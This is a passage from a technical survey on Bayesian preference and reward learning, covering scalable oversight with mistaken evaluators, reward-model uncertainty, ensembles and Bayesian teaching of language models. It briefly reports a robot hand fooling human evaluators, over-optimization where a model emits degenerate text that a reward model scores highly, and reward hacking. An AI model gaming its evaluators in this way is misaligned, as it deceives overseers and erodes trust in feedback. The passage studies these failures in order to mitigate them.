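| ToMi | 77.0% | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| BigToM | 82.4% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0% | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6% | 81.4% | 84.0% |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
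| Average | 63.4% | 80.9% | 82.7% |

The automatic method did almost as well as models specified by hand, so a designer may not have to decide in advance which beliefs and goals matter. However, newer language models outperform GPT-4o, so the method's gain over them may be smaller.

High accuracy on these questions also doesn't show that the probabilities are right. AutoToM decides whether to extend a model by its *entropy*, which measures uncertainty and is 0.69 for an even split between two answers and 0.20 for a split of 95 to 5. It therefore favors models that give confident answers, which works on tests where every question has one correct answer. But if the evidence leaves two explanations equally plausible, as it may for the teacher who visits the Donut Store twice, an even split is correct, and the algorithm will still try to extend the model to get a more confident answer. Zhang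 and colleagues report that the language model can estimate likelihoods poorly when several hypotheses are similar, and that it sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or omits a relevant mental state.

### What an evaluator believes about an AI

Teachers can also be wrong about what the learner did. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts on video. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, but people approved because they thought it was holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such feedback as a judgment of the behavior the person believed they saw. The approval is then good evidence that the person wants the robot to grasp the ball.

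They assume that people judge behavior by its features. Let λ(ξ) be the list of true feature strengths in a behavior ξ, ε(o) the strengths that the evaluator believes are present in an observation o, and R the value of one unit of each feature. The true value of the behavior and the evaluator's feedback are then

$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\,R_i, \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_i \varepsilon_i(o)\,R_i$$

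The learner knows λ and ε, receives the feedback, and has to recover G. For simplicity, Lang and Forré assume that the evaluator reports exact values.

In one example, an evaluator scores blocks of code by four features. A security vulnerability is worth −5, a syntax error −2, simplicity 1 and valid code 3. The fourth block contains a vulnerability that the evaluator does not notice.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Score given |
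|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Block 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Block 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Block 4, as the evaluator sees it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Block 4, in reality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything can solve for the four values, getting −2, 1 and 3 for the last three features and 0 for vulnerabilities, because block 4 received the same score that valid code without a vulnerability would have. It therefore has no reason to avoid vulnerabilities. A learner that models the evaluator's beliefs gets the same values for the other three features, but recognizes that the scores provide no information about vulnerabilities.

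Suppose we add a fifth block that is like block 4, except that the evaluator notices its vulnerability and gives it a score of −2. The second learner can now work out that a vulnerability is worth −2 − 3 = −5. It can also correct the evaluator's mistake by valuing block 4 at −2 instead of 3.

#### The condition for recovering the values

Lang and Forré prove when this works in general. The learner can recover G exactly if the true features of every possible behavior are a weighted sum of the feature lists that the evaluator perceived:

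$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_o Z_{\xi o}\,\varepsilon(o) \quad \text{for every } \xi$$

Such a belief model is called *complete*. The evaluator may misjudge many individual observations, as long as their beliefs across all observations cover every combination of features that can occur. Completeness is also necessary if the learner has no prior restriction on R. Otherwise, prior knowledge can replace some of the feedback. For instance, if the learner already knew that the value of a vulnerability was the negative of some other feature's value, the first four blocks would be enough.

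Exact recovery may be of little use when feedback is imperfect. Suppose the evaluator only faintly suspects the vulnerability in the fifth block, so its believed strength is 0.1. The condition for exact recovery still holds, but an error of 0.5 in that block's score would change the inferred value of a vulnerability by 5.

The learner also needs to know what the evaluator believes, which is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré let it use any belief model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. If the covering model is also complete, the learner still recovers G. These requirements are in tension because a more flexible model is more likely to cover the true one but leaves at least as much ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, which might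 contain human concepts that a linear map can extract, but they report no experiments.

### What behavior alone cannot show

All the work described so far assumes something about how the teacher thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens without such assumptions. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They let the learner see what the person would do in every situation, so neither limited data nor limited computation is an obstacle.

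Armstrong's own example is Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and expect to lose to him. Seeing her flirt with Bob or talk to her friends would normally settle the question. But even complete knowledge of her behavior leaves explanations such as these:

| What Alice wants | How she turns it into behavior |
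|---|---|
| Money | Pursues it, with ordinary human mistakes |
| To lose money | Acts as an ordinary person with the opposite goal would |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed script that lists what she does in each situation |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

All four predict the same behavior, so the learner cannot use data to tell them apart, as with the contrary teacher in the kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner. This ambiguity is much worse than the one between β and the scale of the rewards, which left the order of Alice's preferences intact, because the learner now cannot tell a preference from its opposite. A related theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues shows that, whatever policy such a learner follows, its loss under some reward function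 is at least half the largest loss any policy could suffer.

#### Why simplicity does not help

The usual way to choose between hypotheses that fit equally well is Occam's razor: give simpler ones a higher prior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that explains Alice's behavior can generate that behavior with very little extra code. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behavior itself.
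2. The script and the reward for doing exactly what she does take very little code beyond the behavior. They are therefore close to the simplest possible explanations.
3. The explanation that people would find reasonable has to say which parts of her behavior are mistakes, and how large those mistakes are. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people are willing to pay, and the effect differs between chocolate and wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of additional information.

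They state the third step as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. Critics point out that the reasonable explanation could be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior, because human behavior is also complex. Similarly, the true laws of physics, together with the initial state of the universe, may be the shortest description of everything that happens.

Even if the critics are right, the second row of the table is a problem. A program that searches for the worst action can be as short as one that searches for the best, and reversing the sign of a reward function takes almost no code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove only that the two explanations are equally complex up to a small constant. A difference of ten bits would still favor one explanation by about 1,000 to 1, but these odds would depend on the programming language, and no observation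 of Alice could change them. If the two explanations were equally probable and the only candidates, their reward functions would average to zero, and the learner would have no reason to prefer any action.

The other methods in this section avoid the problem by excluding such explanations. The grid that Evans and colleagues use includes impatient teachers and misinformed ones, but none who systematically seek the worst outcome. The probability of 0.59 for the Vegetarian Cafe depends on that exclusion, and would still depend on it with a finer grid or a longer record of meals.

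#### Can people supply the missing assumptions?

People regularly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions that go beyond simplicity. In a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the problem of inferring preferences "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". An agent could love Bob yet behave in every situation like someone who wants only money, but it would not fit our idea of a human being. A learner could therefore interpret anyone's behavior using the assumptions that people already use to interpret each other.

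A commenter objected that those assumptions are no easier to identify than the preferences, because people's judgments of each other are also behavior and the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong agreed that the assumptions are no easier to identify, but did not consider the problem insoluble. He proposed examining the person's internal structure. Two algorithms can behave identically while one represents winning money as good and the other as bad, and the theorem does not rule out using their internal structure to tell them apart.

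This still requires assuming that people prefer what their brains label as "better", and it requires finding those labels. The commenter doubted that neuroscience could find them within ten years, and Armstrong conceded that the neuroscience in his proposal was mostly science fiction for now.

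## Posteriors over rewards in language models

Developers who train a language model on people's preferences usually begin with a *reward model*, a network that scores an answer to a prompt. It is normally a language model with an output layer that produces one number instead of the next word. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the preferred one labeled. For each pair, the training algorithm computes the Bradley-Terry probability of the label and adjusts the weights to raise it. If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.7, that probability is 0.62, and the push to widen the gap is proportional to the shortfall from 1, which is 0.38. Once the gap reaches 3, the shortfall is only 0.05.

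Training a reward model produces one set of weights, which gives each answer a single score but no measure of how well the data support it. Computing a posterior over all the weights is impractical. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full covariance matrix of even a Gaussian approximation would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers therefore model uncertainty over fewer parameters or use a few samples of the weights.

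| Method | What the distribution covers | Form of the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Variational Preference Learning | The type of user | A Gaussian from a trained network |
| Approximated Variational Alignment | The reward of each token (a word or part of one) | A Gaussian from a trained network |
| Laplace on adapters | A small set of added weights | A Gaussian fitted at the peak |
| Ensembles | The whole reward model | A few separately trained copies |
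| Bayesian teaching | 624 possible sets of preferences | A language model that imitates exact updates |

### Users who want different things

Suppose 70% of users like detailed answers and choose them 95% of the time, while the other 30% like concise answers and choose detailed ones 5% of the time. Over the whole population, the detailed answer wins 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68% of comparisons. A single reward function fitted to these comparisons scores detailed answers 0.75 points higher than concise ones. The correct difference is 2.9 points for users who like detail and −2.9 for those who like concision, so 0.75 fits neither group. With more data, a posterior over single reward functions would only concentrate more tightly around 0.75.

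A learner that allows for two types of user does much better. After a user picks one concise answer, the probability that they belong to the group that prefers concise answers rises from 0.30 to 0.89, and a second such choice raises it to 0.99.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, let the learner discover the types itself. They describe each user by a hidden vector z. The exact likelihood requires an integral over z, so they maximize an evidence lower bound instead. Their method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), works in three steps:

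1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over z.
3. A second network, the decoder, takes a new answer and a value of z drawn from that Gaussian, and outputs a reward.

This is amortized inference over users, because inferring a new user's preferences takes only a pass through the encoder. Comparisons do not determine the scale of the rewards, and in practice the scale varied widely across values of z. Poddar and colleagues therefore also tried replacing each reward with the option's average probability of beating other options in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

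The experiments used artificial users built from UltraFeedback, a public set of answers with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each user cares about one quality. A simpler data set, Pets, has two users who disagree about dogs and cats. The table shows how often reward models based on GPT-2, a small early language model, ranked the user's preferred answer higher.

| Reward model | Pets, disputed pairs | UltraFeedback, two types | UltraFeedback, four types |
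|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 63% | 50% | 53% |
| Distribution over the population | 71% | 50% | 53% |
| VPL | 100% | 75% | 61% |

The model in the second row captures how rewards vary among users but cannot identify the current user. The 50% figures are expected because Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the two types agreed. VPL also stayed ahead when they flipped a quarter of a new user's answers. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions by how much they were expected to reveal about z gave the same performance with half as many questions, which is some evidence that the encoder's uncertainty is useful for ranking questions. But the language model results are accuracies, and a Gaussian that was much too narrow could have produced the same accuracies.

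#### When the encoder stops mattering

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL's encoder often returns nearly the same distribution for every user, a failure called *posterior collapse*. The decoder then ignores z, and VPL acts as a single reward model for all users.

They suggest two causes. Compressing varied and noisy text comparisons into one vector, z, is hard, so early in training z is too unreliable for the decoder to use. A powerful decoder can also predict many choices from the text of the answers alone. Once z no longer helps the decoder, the encoder can minimize the loss by returning the prior, which reduces the divergence penalty to zero.

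Kim and Kim detect collapse by reversing every choice a user made and running the encoder again. The mean should change sign and the variance should stay the same, but a collapsed encoder's output doesn't change. On Pets, VPL passed this test with a 3-billion-parameter model and failed it with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), has three parts. An extra training term pushes the encoder toward this mirror symmetry. A series of learned transformations then bends the Gaussian into a more flexible shape. In these transformations, the part of the encoder's output that reverses with the choices shifts z, and the part that does not reverse stretches it. Finally, the decoder gives z more weight when z carries a clear signal. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model. *Active units* are the components of z whose mean varies noticeably between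 users.

| Data set | Single reward | VPL | VPL active units | SPL | SPL active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.7% | 75.3% | – | 100% | – |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% | 97% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four types, VPL collapsed at every setting Kim and Kim tried, and SPL gained about five points with almost no extra computation. With two types, VPL failed less obviously. Its z varied between users, but its predictions were no better than those of a single reward. The single reward's accuracy of 62.6% suggests that users agreed on many of these pairs, unlike those in the original study, so the two studies' accuracies are not comparable.

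A posterior that avoids collapse can still be inaccurate. The symmetry term compares only the directions of the encoder's outputs, so it does not constrain the size of the variance. The weight on the divergence penalty is a bigger concern. Because the objective averages over a user's comparisons, the correct weight for a user with eight comparisons would be 1/8. Kim and Kim used weights between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, the best-fitting distribution is the one Bayes' rule would give if the user had repeated each choice about 40,000 times.

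*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a reward model that takes a few examples of what the user wants and infers a posterior over the reward in conjugate form, so it can adapt without retraining.

### A reward for every token

A standard reward model scores only finished answers and learns only differences between them. In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) treat writing as a series of decisions, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. This lets them apply AVRIL, the variational method that trains a reward encoder and a Q-network together. Their version, Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), adds two output layers to a language model. One gives the mean and standard deviation of each token's reward, and the other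 gives Q-values, which also determine the probability of each possible next token.

AVA can learn from good answers alone, as AVRIL does. For comparisons, Cai and colleagues add a term that makes the rejected answer less probable. Their derivation gives ln(1 − p) for this term, where p is the probability of the rejected answer, but their training objective uses −ln p. Lowering p from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises ln(1 − p) by only 0.001 but raises −ln p by 6.9. The objective therefore keeps rewarding the model for making rejected answers less probable, even when they are already very improbable. It is also no longer a lower bound on the evidence.

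On three public data sets, AVA ranked the preferred answer higher more often than a Bradley-Terry reward model did.

| Data set | Bradley-Terry, GPT-2 | AVA, GPT-2 | Bradley-Terry, BART | AVA, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 70.0% | 70.3% | 69.0% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness | 69.4% | 72.4% | 67.6% | 74.8% |
| Summaries | 59.3% | 61.8% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

These gains almost disappeared when Cai and colleagues used the GPT-2 reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. On helpfulness, the model trained with AVA won 1.8% of comparisons against the one trained with Bradley-Terry, lost 1.0% and tied the rest. On summaries, it won 18.5% and lost 15.2%. They also trained the language model with AVA without a separate reward model, but acknowledge that this improved little on an established method in most tasks.

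AVA could get these same results with badly wrong standard deviations, because the accuracy test depends only on which answer has the higher reward, and the later training maximizes the mean reward. The standard deviations are suspect because AVA keeps the constraint weight λ, which largely determined how uncertain AVRIL appeared on small grids. The 2026 comparisons with sampling tested AVRIL, not AVA, so AVA's uncertainty estimates remain unchecked.

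### Laplace approximations on adapter weights

Errors in a reward model matter most when a system searches hard for high scores. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. As n grows, the returned answer is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality *over-optimization*, and reinforcement learning causes it too. In one extreme case, a language model answered a question about charitable companies by repeating phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure integrity". The reward model it had trained on scored this answer 7.1, and a larger model that stood in for human judgment scored it −0.9.

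Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, who report this case, try to prevent it by estimating how uncertain each score is. They use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the correction is the product of a 512 × 8 and an 8 × 512 matrix, so it has 8,192 weights instead of 262,144. After ordinary training, they apply the Laplace method to these weights:

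$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad v(x,y) = J\,\Sigma\,J^{\top}$$

F is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the peak, λ is the precision of the Gaussian prior, and J lists how fast the score of answer y to prompt x changes with each weight. The variance v is therefore high if the answer's score depends strongly on weights that are still uncertain after the comparisons.

Even this F is usually too large to store. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, describes the usual shortcut of approximating each matrix's curvature as a product of two smaller matrices. For the 8 × 512 matrix above, this reduces 16.8 million entries to about 262,000.

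The resulting Gaussian is centered on the ordinary score, so a learner that maximized expected reward would pick the same answers as before. Yang and colleagues subtract k times the variance or the standard deviation from each score, which can change the choice. With k = 1 and the variance penalty, an answer with a score of 4 and a variance of 2 drops to 2, below an answer with a score of 3 and a variance of 0.2, which drops to 2.8.

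If the posterior were correct, its mean would already account for the risk of picking overrated answers, and the chosen answers would on average be as good as their expected rewards. Over-optimization, and the fact that the penalty helps, therefore suggest that the reward model's assumptions or the approximation are wrong. The penalty is a practical correction for this.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model supplied the preference labels, and a 70-million-parameter reward model learned from them. A language model then wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With the plain reward model, the gold score of the chosen answer eventually fell as n grew. The penalties considerably reduced this decline, and the variance-based one perhaps did slightly better. The penalty also grew with n, as one would hope for answers unlike the training data.

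Still, Yang and colleagues compared rewards, not probabilities, so nobody knows whether an answer's estimated reward is typically off by 1 when its stated standard deviation is 1. The approximation also describes only one peak of the posterior and, like Bayesian REX, leaves out uncertainty about the frozen part of the network.

### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained on the same task with different random starting points or data orders. Its members resemble samples from a posterior because they all fit the data but disagree where the data only weakly constrain the reward. But nothing ensures that they appear in proportion to their posterior probability, and three to five members would be a small sample even if they did.

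Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Here they are for three imaginary answers, with a multiple of 0.1:

| Answer | Scores from three models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
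| Overrated by one model | 6.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Overrated by all | 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

The two cautious rules rank the sound answer above an answer that only one model overrates, but no rule helps when all the models make the same mistake.

In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimization with either cautious rule, while using the mean still led to over-optimization when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated it. Yang and colleagues found that ensembles clearly beat a single reward model, and that adding Laplace variances to each member helped further.

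Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network three output layers. This network matched the gold reward of a full ensemble of three. However, Yang and colleagues report that other researchers found that ensembles of last layers helped only a little, while ensembles of LoRA adapters did about as well as full ensembles in best-of-n sampling.

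Shared mistakes are a problem for ensembles. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews evidence that ensembles are more robust when their members differ from the start of pretraining, and not just in the final training on preferences, but even these members share some failures. The paper also describes a more direct test of the uncertainty by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in 2022. They found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to the actual error, and that choosing new comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. They attributed this partly to the members all starting from the same language model. An ensemble can therefore improve the chosen answers and still give a poor estimate of how wrong a score might be.

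*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for replacing the single score with a full distribution and deriving the correction from it. One of its two derivations assumes that an adversary can shift the distribution to lower the expected reward, subject to a penalty of τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original distribution. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, this gives μ − v/(2τ), the variance penalty with k = 1/(2τ). If the divergence instead has a fixed limit, the same calculation gives the standard deviation penalty. Both formulas require an accurate estimate of the variance.

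### Teaching a language model to imitate exact updates

A language model can also learn to do the updating itself. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) chose a problem small enough that the exact posterior can be computed. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user then reveals which one they wanted.

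A simulated user gives each of the four features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Excluding the user whose weights are all 0, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. The exact Bayesian assistant starts with equal probabilities for all of them, updates the probabilities after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. Its accuracy on new sets of flights was 58% after one round and 81% after five.

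Language models did much worse. The best of eight, Llama 3 70B, reached 58% accuracy after five rounds, and several stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing. People who played the assistant improved from 39% to 47%.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on 6,240 five-round conversations. In one version of the conversations, the assistant was an oracle that always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it was the Bayesian assistant, which sometimes recommended the wrong flight.

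| Accuracy after five rounds | Untrained | Oracle-taught | Bayes-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Language models learn better from the Bayesian assistant's guesses, which are sometimes wrong, than from the oracle's correct answers, likely because the oracle uses information that the language model cannot see. Suppose that, given the choices so far, 70% of the remaining possible users want flight 1 and 30% want flight 3. The oracle recommends flight 1 in some conversations and flight 3 in others that look the same, while the Bayesian assistant makes the same recommendation in all of them. With unlimited data, the model would learn the 70–30 split from the oracle's answers, but with limited data those answers are a noisier signal than the Bayesian assistant's.

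#### Transfer to other tasks

The Bayes-taught models also did better on tasks outside their training. For Gemma, accuracy on hotel recommendations was 37% without training, 53% after oracle teaching and 66% after Bayesian teaching. On a shopping task with real product descriptions, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. An approximate learner would be most useful on tasks like this one, where no exact assistant exists because nobody can list all the possible preferences. The advantage also held when flights had up to eight features, which allow 390,624 possible users.

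With 500 human participants as users, every assistant was less accurate, because people did not always choose according to the preferences they had stated. Untrained models did well from the start, probably because most people like cheap flights, but these models did not improve over the rounds. Qiu and colleagues report that the Bayes-taught models did better here than the exact assistant. The exact assistant computes its posterior correctly but falsely assumes that users never make mistakes and that all preferences are equally common.

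#### Looking for the posterior inside the model

Bayes-taught models agreed with the exact assistant's recommendations about 80% of the time, but this agreement is only weak evidence about the probabilities behind the recommendations. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for those probabilities inside Gemma by training linear decoders to read the exact assistant's beliefs from the model's internal activity.

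For the Bayes-taught model, the average divergence between the decoded and exact beliefs was 0.25 before the last choice and 0.35 after it, compared with 0.40 and 0.45 for the oracle-taught model. For scale, if the exact assistant were certain of a weight, decoded beliefs assigning that weight a probability of 78% would give a divergence of 0.25. The decoded beliefs are related to the exact posterior but clearly different from it, though part of the difference may come from the decoders.

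They also tested whether the model uses these beliefs. When they overwrote its activity with a pattern representing, for example, a strong preference for low prices, its recommendations matched what the new belief implied with a balanced accuracy of 77%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not. The oracle-taught model scored 52%, close to chance.

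Finally, they passed the decoded beliefs to ordinary code that computes expected utilities. With the Bayes-taught model's beliefs, the code's recommendations agreed with the exact assistant's 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own recommendations. For the oracle-taught model, the same step raised agreement from 69% to 78%. The Bayes-taught model thus makes nearly full use of its beliefs, and most of its remaining error seems to come from errors in those beliefs.

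Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the probabilities the model gives to the three flights are more extreme than the exact assistant's. This is unsurprising, because training showed the model only which flight the assistant recommended, not how close the decision was. These probabilities are therefore an unreliable guide to how unsure such a model is.

#### Learning what to ask

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) applies the idea to a learner that also chooses its questions. In one of its three tasks, a simulated user has hidden weights for eight attributes of films. The learner asks ten questions about pairs of films and then recommends one of 40 other films. The weights have 10⁸ possible combinations, so the teacher that the language model imitates itself only approximates the posterior. The teacher uses a variational Gaussian with independent weights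 and asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

An 8-billion-parameter model learned to write down the current belief before each question. The average rank of its recommended film, on a scale where 0 is best, fell from 0.50 to 0.10. Writing out the beliefs closed much of the gap with the teacher, which scored 0.07. Students did not consistently improve when a more accurate posterior replaced the teacher's variational one, but they were consistently worse when the teacher's questions were replaced with random ones.

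The skill did not carry over to a type of task missing from the training data. This is consistent with the flight results, because recommending hotels has the same structure as recommending flights, while Li and colleagues' other tasks involved decoding hidden circuits and guessing words. Models trained by imitation seem to learn a way of updating that works for similar problems, but so far there is little evidence that they learn Bayesian inference in general.

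## Choosing actions from an approximate posterior

A learner can often choose well even when its probabilities are inaccurate, as the Bayes-taught language models did. How inaccurate they can be depends on whether the learner has one choice to make, risks a rare disaster, or can still ask questions.

### What a single choice requires

A learner that makes one choice and then stops needs only each action's average utility under the posterior. Two posteriors with very different shapes lead to the same choice if they give the same averages. If each approximate average is within ε of its exact value, the chosen action's exact average is at most 2ε below that of the best action.

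The household assistant choosing between a garden visit and a non-refundable season pass could tolerate a large error in its approximate posterior. The pass becomes the better choice only when the probability of "garden" exceeds 0.85. The exact probability was 0.73, so any approximation below 0.85, even 0.2, would have led to the right choice.

A learner can still get the averages badly wrong if it treats its beliefs about the world as independent of its beliefs about the teacher. Suppose the teacher presses an unmarked button on a drinks machine and walks away happy with the cup. The learner concludes that the button makes the drink the teacher wants, but it doesn't know whether that is tea or coffee. Now the learner has to bring the teacher a drink, and it can either press the button or fetch a juice that is worth 0.7 to the teacher whether they prefer tea or coffee.

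| Button makes | Teacher wants | Value of pressing | Joint posterior | Product of separate posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tea | Coffee | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Coffee | Tea | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Coffee | Coffee | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| *Average value of pressing* | | | 1 | 0.5 |

The learner presses the button if it uses the joint posterior, but with the separate posteriors it fetches the juice and loses 0.3, even though its probabilities for the button and for the teacher's wish are both exact. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which lets a learner plan with the average reward function, does not apply here because it assumes the learner knows what its actions do.

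A mean-field variational fit leads to a different mistake. It must give the two impossible rows zero probability, so it puts all the probability on one of the others, say tea and tea. The learner then presses the button, which is the right choice. But if the machine breaks, the learner will make tea by hand, expecting a value of 1. The exact expectation is 0.5, so the juice would be better. Whether an approximation is good enough therefore depends on which options the learner has.

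Averages are also not enough for a learner designed to avoid bad outcomes, as the cautious policies in the grid worlds are, or for one that can learn more before it acts.

### How many samples a decision needs

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) show in *One and Done?* that a decision may need far fewer posterior samples than the thousands statisticians often draw to describe a posterior. They wanted to explain why people often seem to base judgments on one or two samples, but their calculation applies to any learner.

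Suppose one of two options is right, and the exact posterior gives the better option a probability p of being the right one. The learner draws k samples and picks the option that most of them favor. If q is the probability that this is the better option, the learner is right with probability

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

With p = 0.7 and three samples, q = 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, so the learner is right 61% of the time, compared with 70% if it used the exact posterior. The last column averages over all values of p from 0.5 to 1.

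| Samples | Picks the better option (p = 0.7) | Is right (p = 0.7) | Is right, averaged over p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random guess) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 67% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% | 71% |
| 11 | 92% | 67% | 73% |
| Exact posterior | 100% | 70% | 75% |

On average, one sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing, and more samples may not be worth the time. Suppose a right choice earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, an action takes five seconds, and a sample takes one second. With one sample per decision, the learner makes 600 decisions an hour and earns 200 points on average. With three samples, its decisions are more accurate, but it makes only 450 an hour and earns 180 points on average. Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best under these payoffs if an action takes less than about ten times as long as a sample.

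These samples have to be independent draws from the exact posterior. A Markov chain may need thousands of steps to produce one, but a learner can reuse the same samples for many decisions, which makes drawing more of them worthwhile.

#### Rare disasters

The calculation also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. With one sample, the household assistant would buy the season pass 73% of the time, even though the visit is worth more on average. With five samples, it would still buy the pass 21% of the time.

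Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where one chamber in six holds a bullet. A player who imagines five random outcomes has a 40% chance of never imagining the fatal one. They suggest drawing high-stakes possibilities more often than their probability warrants. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that people do something similar, and that bringing extreme events to mind so easily may be a rational use of limited time.

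To keep the estimate unbiased, the learner has to give the extra draws less weight. Suppose an action gains 1 point, except under a hypothesis with probability 0.001, where it loses 10,000. Its expected utility is about −9, but a learner with 100 ordinary samples has a 90% chance of missing the disaster and taking the action. If the learner instead draws the disaster half the time and gives each such draw a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, it will reject the action after ten draws in all but about one case in a thousand. This only works for disasters that the learner knows to look for.

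### Fitting the approximation to the decision

Oversampling disasters adapts the approximation to what is at stake. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, turn this idea into a general method, *loss-calibrated inference*. They measure an approximation q by how much worse its decisions are under the true posterior p:

$$d(p, q) = \text{Loss}_p(a_q) - \text{Loss}_p(a_p)$$

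Here a_q is the best action under q, a_p is the best action under p, and both losses are averages over p. An approximation can score zero, the best possible score, even if its shape differs from that of p.

Their example is a nuclear power plant whose operator doesn't know its exact temperature. For illustration, suppose the posterior has two peaks, one at 300°C with 90% of the probability and one at 330°C with 10%, each with a standard deviation of 5°C. The plant melts down above 325°C, which has a loss of 100, and shutting it down has a loss of 5.

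| Distribution | Probability of meltdown | Expected loss if the plant runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 8.4% | 8.4 | Shut down |
| Gaussian on the main peak | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Keep running |
| Gaussian with the exact mean and variance | 1.6% | 1.6 | Keep running |
| Gaussian with the exact mean and a standard deviation of 14°C | 5.8% | 5.8 | Shut down |

The second row is roughly what variational inference would return, and the third is what expectation propagation is meant to return. The Gaussian in the last row is wider than the exact posterior, whose standard deviation is 10.3°C, but it leads to the right decision.

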